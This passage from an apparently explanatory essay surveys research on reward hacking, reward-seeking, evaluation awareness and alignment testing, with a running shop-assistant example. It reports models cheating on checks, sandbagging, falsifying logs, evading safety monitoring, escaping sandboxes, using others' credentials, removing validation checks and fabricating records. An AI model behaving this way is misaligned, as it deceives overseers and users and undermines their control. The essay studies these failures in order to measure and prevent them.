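Better data explains a good part of the results. The rewriting step that cut misbehaviour from 19% to about 1% improved the replies in every respect that Claude could judge. When Zhang and colleagues trained on unchecked, unrevised first drafts of their dilemmas, the email agent's rate after RL was 20.3% instead of 9.0%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the choice of model for writing the documents changed scores by 8 to 9 points when the templates were identical. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of teaching reasons. However, data quality cannot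 explain the cheese result. Both models trained on the same examples, and nothing suggests that one set of documents was better than the other, but the documents gave different reasons and the models generalised in different directions.

The RL scenarios with unused tools are direct evidence that variety helps. But variety alone does not explain the advice result, because the same range of dilemmas with unrevised replies had little effect. In the beneficial-trait study, Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise saw no significant gain when they kept the conversations varied but rewarded generic helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues tested the amount of material per situation by drawing more tasks from a fixed set of 935 starting situations. The email agent's rate fell from 9.8% with one task pair per situation to 1.1% with two, but was 3.8% with eight. Kutasov and colleagues nearly tripled their honeypot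 data by the same method, and misbehaviour fell from about 3% to about 1%, but this added more examples of one kind of temptation rather than new kinds of situation.

The main evidence that models learn principles is the cheese experiment, the fall in policy misuse and the importance of the chain of thought in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But detailed subrules did about as well as explanations in one study and provided much of the benefit in another. A model with enough subrules may act as if it understood their purpose in every case they cover. It should differ from a model that does understand their purpose in cases the subrules miss, but the specifications and the tests mostly concerned the same few temptations.

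Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide the most direct evidence against the importance of reasons. They trained versions of a model on the same rules with no reason, with the reason given in the model's constitution, or with the reason that the rules serve American interests. These differences had little effect on the model's later behaviour. When they then used RL to reward breaking the rules, all three versions learned to break them. The trained models also tended to argue that their rules did not cover the case at hand, as in the paper's title.

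American interests are a strange reason for refusing to help somebody hurt people, and a reason that explained the rule better might have held up better. The experiment was also a harder test of stated reasons than the cheese experiment. Li and colleagues' cheese chats fit both explanations, so the documents could determine which one the model learned, but Khursheed and colleagues rewarded behaviour that contradicted the rules under every explanation. A stated reason can help determine which of several principles a model learns when all of them fit the training data, but it may have little effect once the reward favours behaviour that fits none of them.

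The shop could run the missing experiment by training two assistants on the same corrections of customers who overestimate their warranties. Each assistant would also train on its own set of documents explaining the corrections, with both sets equal in length and quality. The first set would explain them by the customer's need for accurate information, and the second by the cost of false claims to the shop. The shop would then test both assistants, in chat and with tools, on customers who underestimate their warranties, a case neither set mentions. If only the first assistant tells these customers about the months they have left, the reasons made the difference. The shop could then train both assistants on customers' ratings and see how long the first keeps correcting people who would rather hear that they are covered.

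## Behaviour that depends on being graded

Every conversation in the shop assistant's training ends with a score, and most conversations in the shop do not. The assistant may therefore learn one way of acting for situations where a score seems to be at stake and keep another for the rest. One can write such a policy as a mixture,

π(y | x) = g(x) · π_score(y | x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_plain(y | x)

where g(x), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly situation x resembles a graded one. Suppose the assistant corrects false warranty claims 98% of the time under π_score and 60% of the time under π_plain. In training, with g at 0.95, it corrects 96% of them. In the shop, with g at 0.1, it corrects 64%, although the customers and their kettles are the same. The difference can also run the other way. If the grader is easy to fool, π_score is the policy that cheats, and ordinary use brings out the better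 behaviour.

A model with a stable bad persona would misbehave whatever the value of g. Reward hacking does not require a mixture either, because a model can learn a fixed trick that passes the checks without representing a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from "reward-seeking", in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. A reward-seeker may never cheat if honest work scores best. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers.

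### When cheating on code spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provide the best-known evidence that learning to cheat leads to other misbehaviour, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used prompts or training on synthetic documents to tell models about shortcuts that pass a coding task's checks without solving the task. They then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the shortcuts worked. Models that learned to use the shortcuts also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect, so learning to cheat seems to have caused it.

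Nobody outside Anthropic could check this on the same models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute) repeated the experiment with four open models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS. When the system prompt described the shortcuts, all four learned to cheat in most runs, even though the prompt also asked them not to. When the models knew about the shortcuts only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

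The misbehaviour spread less evenly than in Anthropic's work. In one of the most affected runs, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Most of that came from one test, where the model had a chance to frame a colleague and misbehaved 65% of the time. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. In a second run with the same settings, it misbehaved 39% of the time on the framing test. The same RL with the shortcuts disabled also made this model slightly more misaligned, so cheating does not account for the whole 12.8%. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour, which did not happen in Anthropic's work.

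In a side result from Golechha and colleagues, the larger Olmo model learned the shortcut under a high penalty for moving far from the starting policy, but its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the shortcut and misbehaved more in the other tests. They suggest that cheating without mentioning it in the chain of thought may be closer to memorising a trick. A memorised trick would teach the model little about what sort of character it is, so less would carry over to other situations.

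### Permission to take the shortcut

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by preventing the cheating and by making safety training more varied. They also reduced it with inoculation prompting, which does not prevent the cheating. Developers add a sentence to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is allowed, then remove it after training.

The persona account of Marks and colleagues explains why this could work. Suppose an honest assistant takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of attempts and a dishonest one in 60%. Each rewarded shortcut multiplies by 30 the odds that the assistant is dishonest. If the prompt permits the shortcut, the honest assistant might take it in 50% of attempts, and if the dishonest one stays at 60%, the factor falls to 1.2. In much the same way, a harmless purpose protected the models that wrote insecure code for teaching. The protection depends on how much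 the permission raises the honest assistant's rate, and even at a factor of 1.2, ten rewarded shortcuts multiply the odds of dishonesty by about six.

A model trained with inoculation still learns the shortcut, because training still rewards it. The model may also keep a broader tendency to misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it, so that the model passes the usual tests but still misbehaves when something in the prompt resembles its training. The paper cites a critique of inoculation prompting by Maxime Riché and a co-author, who argue that this dependence on the prompt confounds the published results. If the model has learned to misbehave when the prompt grants permission, inoculation will appear to have worked in any test that omits the permission.

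Suppose the shop knows that its graders overrate agreeable replies, so it adds a line to every training prompt stating that pleasing the customer is fine in this exercise. As intended, the assistant confirms false claims in training but corrects them in the shop. Then a manager adds a line to the system prompt stating that keeping customers happy is what counts. The assistant may start confirming false claims again, because the new line resembles the one that was in the prompt when training rewarded it for doing so.

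### Eighty environments with loopholes

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that gives evidence against a general bad persona. They used large-scale RL to train an Opus-sized Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew had loopholes. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a developer that made little effort to find and close loopholes.

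In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its permitted area and attacked outside systems to get the answers, in one case after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. In these cases, it wrote in its chain of thought that it strongly wanted a high score. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, so the loopholes are a plausible cause.

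Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was evident. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it did no worse than the regular model on such tests, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its developer's control. A visible grader, together with a prompt saying that it would be graded, could get it to do these things. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current episode. In terms of the mixture, the training had greatly changed π_score but had changed π_plain little.

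The cheating spread in the 2025 experiment but stayed with graded tasks in this one. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a simple excuse is enough to contain it. The model may treat fooling a grader as something it does to get through training, so it doesn't have to see itself as a villain. The excuse would then have the same effect as an inoculation prompt, though nobody wrote one. But the two experiments also differ in the models, the environments and how the models learned about the shortcuts, and no controlled comparison separates these possible causes.

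One of the researchers says it is very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned, because most of these tests contain no obvious grader. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and calls the matter "unsettled science".

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Hacker-Opus came from a deliberate attempt to produce bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether ordinary RL makes a model attend to its grader. A model's stated reasons don't reliably show this, since it can act on beliefs it never writes down. Telling it in the prompt what the grader prefers is also unreliable, because models can be suspicious of such claims. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents.

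Their simplest test uses two interchangeable ways of writing a repeated operation in Python, list comprehensions and for-loops. Suppose a model reads many documents implying that graders reward comprehensions, and starts to write them. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. To separate these, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature f and the other authority its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. Their measure is

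grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where G is the grader's preference and D the other authority's. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that merely had comprehensions on its mind would show no gap, because both copies read about them equally often. A model that sided with the other authority would have a negative one.

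They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

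The same held for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then cannot finish the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The two copies of the early checkpoint behaved much the same, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on which belief it held. The results were similar in a second test, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports for a regulator.

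The method also passed two checks on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The team also trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks each model's largest gap was in favour of its own target. However, the method only shows whom a model sides with in a conflict, not how much it seeks reward in absolute terms.

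It also leaves open what such a model does when nobody is grading. Meinke, one of the Apollo researchers, says a reward-seeker might behave very badly in unfamiliar situations or perfectly well. A large grader gap is a reason to distrust good test scores, but it does not by itself predict bad behaviour in the shop.

### Reasoning about how a task is scored

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the model's written reasoning in the same o3 run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. For instance, a model that has to report safety readings might consider how a scoring program would judge its report. Such reasoning became more common in both alignment and capability tests over the course of capabilities training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model described the situation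 as a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment scenarios.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in talk of being evaluated, which also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Incentives seem to matter more. In a scenario where the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment, such talk increased significantly during training. It did not increase significantly in a version where scoring below the threshold blocks deployment and the model therefore had no reason to underperform.

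Training for alignment had mixed effects on this reasoning. The table compares the model at the end of capabilities training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, before | After | Misaligned actions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
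| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model learned to act well for good reasons or that it stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

A model can reason about its grade without cheating or malice. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of the training, and OpenAI found no sign of a misaligned persona, even on some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about the grade in only about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

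*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* adds that the behaviour depends on the concept of reward, not just on a hint being conspicuous. A checkpoint from late in RL exploited hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss". It did so more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3, so further training had reduced the tendency, at least where the model showed it openly.

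### Steering towards an automated grader

If a model has a separate way of acting for graded tasks, it should be possible to switch it on by changing the model's internal activity. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a script will verify the answer or a human will evaluate it. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity of one layer while the model worked on other tasks.

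Steering towards the automated grader made the model more likely to cause a death or leak company secrets in two fictional agent scenarios. In text adventures, it killed and sought power more often. It also gave more false answers that contradicted its own knowledge, sometimes reasoning that a common misconception would probably be marked correct on a trivia test. Steering towards the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effect, and made the model more likely to give a better answer that would score worse.

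Some results went against this pattern. The model deceived and manipulated less in the text adventures when steered towards the automated grader. Refusals of harmful requests did not clearly change. When steered towards the human, the model cheated more on a set of impossible coding tasks and was more sycophantic on three benchmarks, though the researchers have low confidence in the sycophancy results. Those results may matter most for a shop assistant, since its false confirmations are meant for a person.

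The researchers believe the measurements but are unsure how to interpret them. They tested one direction in one small model, and steering may produce states that no realistic prompt would. A reader who replied on the same page raised another problem. A script that verifies an answer and a human who evaluates it differ in who does the grading, and also in whether the grade depends on correctness or overall quality. The reader separated these two differences and included a random direction of the same size as a control. Each cell below gives the result with the direction subtracted, then added.

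| Direction | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Machine rather than human | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Correctness rather than quality | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 | 85.3% / 85.7% |

The random direction changed the rate of leaks by 46 points, so the leak results are weak evidence. The reward-hacking gap, which compares how well answers satisfy a stated scoring rule with how good they are, is more informative because the random direction barely changed it. For this gap, the grader's identity mattered much more than the criterion. For causing a death, the criterion mattered at least as much as the grader's identity. "Automated grading" is therefore too simple a name for what the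 original direction represents.

### Habits, goals and split personas

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which have often cheated on benchmarks, don't cheat in nostalgebraist's own programming work. They do show tics there, such as overconfidence and a clickbait prose style. The proposed explanation, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, is that training produces both reflexes and goal-seeking. A reflex stays the same whatever the circumstances, so Claude keeps its style even after a user has objected a hundred times. Goal-seeking adapts, so a model tries another route to a high score when one fails. Nostalgebraist claims that reflexes carry over to ordinary use and goal-seeking does not, much as people who leave school keep their working habits but stop looking for the mark scheme.

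One person's experience is weak evidence, and much of it comes from discussions of software design, where there is no score to cheat for. Other heavy users report that models do cheat in ordinary programming, especially in long runs without supervision. Graded training tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, while most everyday use is short and closely supervised, so autonomy could explain some of what nostalgebraist attributes to grading. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the disagreement is about how often they do so outside graded tasks.

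John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between two kinds of grader. A model can hack a program that checks for one result, but a rubric that a judge applies to a realistic request is harder to guess, and the easiest way to satisfy it may be to do what the user wants. Astral Codex Ten interprets his view to mean that models correctly treat people as more like the second kind of grader, which they can flatter but not hack, so they misbehave towards users in subtler ways.

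The researchers who ran the steering experiment favour the split-persona explanation. They think RL teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the persona most likely to earn reward there. The sum used earlier for traits, B_d = T + L_d, can illustrate this if B_d now stands for the tendency to cheat in domain d. If hackable coding tasks raise both the common part, T, and the local part for coding by 1, and honest conversations lower T by 1, then T returns to its starting value but the local part for coding stays 1 higher. More honest conversations would further reduce cheating in chat but might barely reduce it in coding. The researchers also expect a model with a strong good persona to cheat by making excuses, such as concluding that a real system must be a simulation. They reason that such a model would almost never openly decide to do wrong, so RL would have almost no such decisions to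 reinforce.

A single character that tries to please graders would explain many of the same observations as split personas. If the model's beliefs about the grader change while the situation stays the same, a grader-pleaser should change its behaviour, but a persona tied to the look of a task should not. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoints did change their behaviour, which favours the grader-pleaser. The steering results favour split personas, since it is hard to see why an automated grader would reward killing somebody in an unrelated story. But steering in a random direction could also have large effects in the same scenarios, so this evidence is weaker. A model could also contain both, if one of its personas is a character that studies graders.

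### The assistant without a grader

Suppose the shop assistant is trained on the kettle rubric from earlier, in which stating the true warranty earns three of the five points and courtesy earns one. A language model grades the replies and always gives the courtesy point for a stock apology. After training, the assistant talks to customers who haven't been asked to score anything. The accounts differ in how they predict the assistant will behave with these customers, and in how they predict it will behave if a manager adds a customer satisfaction target to the system prompt.

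| Account | No sign of a grader | Satisfaction target in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable trait | As truthful as in training | Just as truthful |
| Reflexes carry over, goal-seeking does not | Corrects claims by habit, and apologises even to customers who find it irritating | May start working out what earns a high rating |
| People resemble rubric judges | Mostly does what the customer wants, with some flattery | Similar, with more flattery |
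| Reward-seeking | Undetermined, and depends on its other training or on a grader it imagines | Confirms the false claim if it expects customers to rate agreement more highly |
| Split personas | Truthful, if the chat resembles its training conversations | Depends on which training tasks the new prompt resembles |

Most accounts predict that the assistant will tell customers the truth in ordinary chat (the first column), so a good record there would do little to show which account is right. Their predictions differ more when there is a satisfaction target, particularly if the customer is wrong and would be pleased to be told they are right.

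Rubric training on social scenarios also differs from the training behind the most alarming results. Hacker-Opus and the open models learned to cheat on tasks with exploitable checks, and the o3 run trained for capabilities. None of these experiments trained a model only on conversations that a judge scored for honesty and care. If Schulman is right, an assistant trained that way is less likely to develop a separate way of acting for graded tasks, because its graded conversations look like its real ones. But such an assistant is usually built from a model that has also had a lot of RL on automatically checked tasks, and the shop may one day give it a similar task. For example, the shop might ask it to close 200 refund requests overnight, with a counter showing how many remain and no customer present. That situation would be much more like the automatically checked tasks than like a conversation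 about a kettle.

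## How to test whether trained behaviour carries over

Before giving the assistant those 200 refund requests, the shop could test it with invented customers. If the assistant was honest with all of them, the shop would still need to know whether training had already covered such cases and whether the assistant had recognised that it was being tested.

### What makes a test held out

A test is held out if it had no influence on the training. At a minimum, its scenarios must not be in the training set. If the shop writes 1,000 kettle conversations, trains on 900 and tests on the other 100, neither set will include situations the author didn't think of, such as a customer who underestimates her warranty. Someone else should therefore write the test, preferably without seeing the training scenarios. The test should also use a different format from the training, such as a task with refund tools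 instead of a chat, because the assistant may be honest only in exchanges that look like its training.

Designers can also spoil a test by using it to choose a training method. Suppose the shop tries 20 methods, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the shop keeps the method that passed, the pass is weak evidence that the method works, even though the shop never trained on the test.

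In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner use separate tests for developing, choosing and evaluating training methods. AI agents develop the methods by trying to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then choose among the leading methods using another benchmark, which the agents never see. Finally, they test the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit they didn't use to choose it.

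### Scores that training has targeted

Suppose an assistant that is truthful in general would pass a set of insurance scenarios 95% of the time, and one that is truthful only about warranties would pass 20%. A pass multiplies the odds that an assistant is truthful in general by 4.75. If training on those scenarios then raises both pass rates to 99%, a pass no longer changes the odds.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. OpenAI reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production (ordinary use after release). The production data were better evidence of success than the evaluation scores, because the developers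 had been working to raise those scores.

A test also stops being informative when every model passes it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it planned to stop publishing results from its standard set of disallowed requests because recent models handled them almost perfectly. The replacement set consists of difficult conversations representative of those in production. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

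Tests built from an earlier model's failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail in 2% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test built only from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second 98%, although neither is better overall.

### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

If an assistant fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

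p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, because any higher rate would produce 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. A shop with 100,000 customers a year therefore cannot rule out misleading nearly 1,000 of them. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Trials are often not fully independent. If the shop writes 30 situations and rewords each one ten times, the assistant may behave the same way in all ten versions. The 300 trials then provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 9.5%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, even 300 independent trials with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

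The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose 4% of the shop's customers bought their kettles second-hand and the assistant misleads half of them, but the test includes no such customers. Then 2% of all customers get a false answer, twice the supposed maximum. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without revealing the problem.

Test designers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on situations where they expect them. But the failure rate in such a test does not estimate the rate in ordinary use unless the designers know how often those situations arise.

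### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better or worse than it does in use. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned that a model may change its behaviour to fit what it thinks the evaluator wants. More capable models notice inconsistent tool responses and contrived obstacles more easily, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

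In OpenAI and Apollo Research's earlier study of covert action, models misbehaved more when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning. This is evidence that such awareness can make a model look safer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, accepts that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may be misleading.

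In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published evidence that a test can also make models look worse than they are in production. According to Infobae, they compared how six models behaved on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

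Models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, but success depended on what the model thought the test was for. The rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. A model that suspects an injection has a reason to ignore text telling it to stop.

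The shop could see the same effect if its records contained the note "Check with the supplier before quoting this warranty". The assistant might treat the note as a colleague's advice and follow it in ordinary work, but suspect a trap in an obvious test and quote the warranty without checking.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and production cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The models' guesses may also reflect differences between the test cases. For example, a warning that looks more like an injection could both prompt the wrong guess and be harder to handle correctly. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so OpenAI thinks the test is still useful for comparing models. It is much less useful for predicting how often a given model will ignore a warning, because the gap between test and production results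 varied too widely across the six models for one correction to fit them all.

These findings are compatible with the study of covert action. A model that adapts to the apparent purpose of a test will look better than it is if it infers that purpose correctly, and may look worse if it doesn't. Removing every mention of testing from a model's reasoning would not necessarily show how it behaves in ordinary use, because the model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

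In the o3 run, the model's awareness of being tested grew during capabilities training. A speaker in the discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* attributes this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to alignment training. Developers therefore need to recheck how convincing a test is after either kind of training.

### Replaying real conversations

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method called deployment simulation, which uses real conversations and so gives a model fewer signs of a test. As The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes it, the method works like this:

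1. The researchers take anonymised conversations that users had with an earlier model.
2. They keep all the messages up to a certain point and remove the earlier model's next reply.
3. The new, unreleased model writes that reply instead.
4. The researchers search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They also count how often each known kind occurs, which gives them a forecast.
5. After release, they make the same count in the new model's real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

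A test of the simulation method covered four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a category changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which was barely better than chance.

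The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them before they could see its real usage data, whereas they analysed the other three models after the results were known. The 92% also measures only whether the forecasts correctly predicted that a problem would become more or less common. A shop that wants to know whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 customers will get a false answer also needs the forecast rate to be accurate.

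The researchers asked a model whether it was in a test. It labelled standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, but did so for only 5.4% of real conversations and a similarly low share of simulated ones. The simulation also revealed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web. The researchers say the simulation would have caught this before release.

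Replaying conversations is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model run them on real systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code and a database of earlier tool responses. An evaluation system could barely distinguish these simulated workflows from real ones, but a more capable model might be able to. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when it is built from real conversations.

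The method also works poorly for behaviour that builds up over a conversation, because the earlier replies come from a different model. If a new shop assistant flatters customers a little more with each reply, a replayed conversation won't show the build-up, because the old assistant wrote the first nine replies before the new one writes the tenth. There are also no conversations to replay for tasks the old assistant never handled, such as overnight refunds, and users may change how they use a model once it can do more.

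Very rare failures remain hard to find. A failure that occurs once in 20 million conversations has about a 6% chance of appearing in 1.3 million. A failure that does appear is counted only if the evaluation system recognises it.

Outside researchers can use the method without a developer's private data. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still useful. Jagadeesh and colleagues saw smaller gains on data from real users, so conversations like those in WildChat would be a good addition to any test of trained traits.

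### Fixed tests, monitoring and audits

In its December account, OpenAI combines three ways of measuring alignment. One is to run fixed tests for problems that developers already know about. For GPT-6.2, these include checks on whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can compare successive models and notice when an old problem returns, but they need other methods to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

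Monitoring covers a wider range of situations. During RL, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment at successive training steps to see when a behaviour appears and decide whether to change the run. If the shop assistant began confirming more false claims halfway through training, its designer could check which replies the grader had been rewarding. Monitoring after release also covers real customers, but the shop may discover a failure only after it has harmed somebody.

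In adversarial audits, AI agents with plenty of computing power look for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that some models in these audits used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in their way, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. Unlike a fixed test, an auditor can follow up a suspicious reply with a harder case.

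RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* adds that an audit's results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Suppose an auditor gets the shop assistant to lie once in 50,000 attempts. This shows that the assistant can lie, but it could lie to customers more or less often than that, because the auditor chose the attempts to provoke a lie. If a second auditor finds no lies, the assistant may be safer, or the second auditor may be worse at finding them.

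One of OpenAI's incidents shows why tests need to cover a range of situations. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to also cover monitoring notifications. A fixed test of obedience might count this as following the instruction, and a test of tampering with security might never include an instruction about Slack.

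### Do fixes aimed at benchmarks stay narrow?

Training a model to do well on particular benchmarks may not improve it much beyond them. Chen and colleagues provide evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Their automated researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy and some other failures automatically.

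For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. They could neither use benchmark data nor copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on benchmark b:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

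A rise from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is only 20%. A large gain on one benchmark therefore cannot make up for small gains on the others. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly reduced general capability.

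For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's audits of one, three or five turns, models trained with these methods did better than untrained models for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, since the result did not generalise when the agents optimised only one. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the full set used three different kinds of attack, so a method that blocked only one would have scored badly. This also helps explain why Kutasov and colleagues' first training set, with thousands of examples of much the same temptation, helped so little.

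The held-out benchmarks tested the same named failure as the ones the agents optimised, so they provide no evidence that a fix for sycophancy also reduces, say, privacy violations. In a further experiment, the agents improved all ten behaviours together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

Chen and colleagues also compared the automated methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best automated method did better on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The results on new benchmarks and Petri are better evidence about generalisation than this comparison.

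Anthropic notes that Petri is only a proxy for real-world misalignment, and that the study did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. This is worth testing because The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model against covert action and then optimised it only for performance, its deceptive actions increased again. A developer whose model passes a safety test halfway through training should repeat the test at the end.

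### Predicting what training will change

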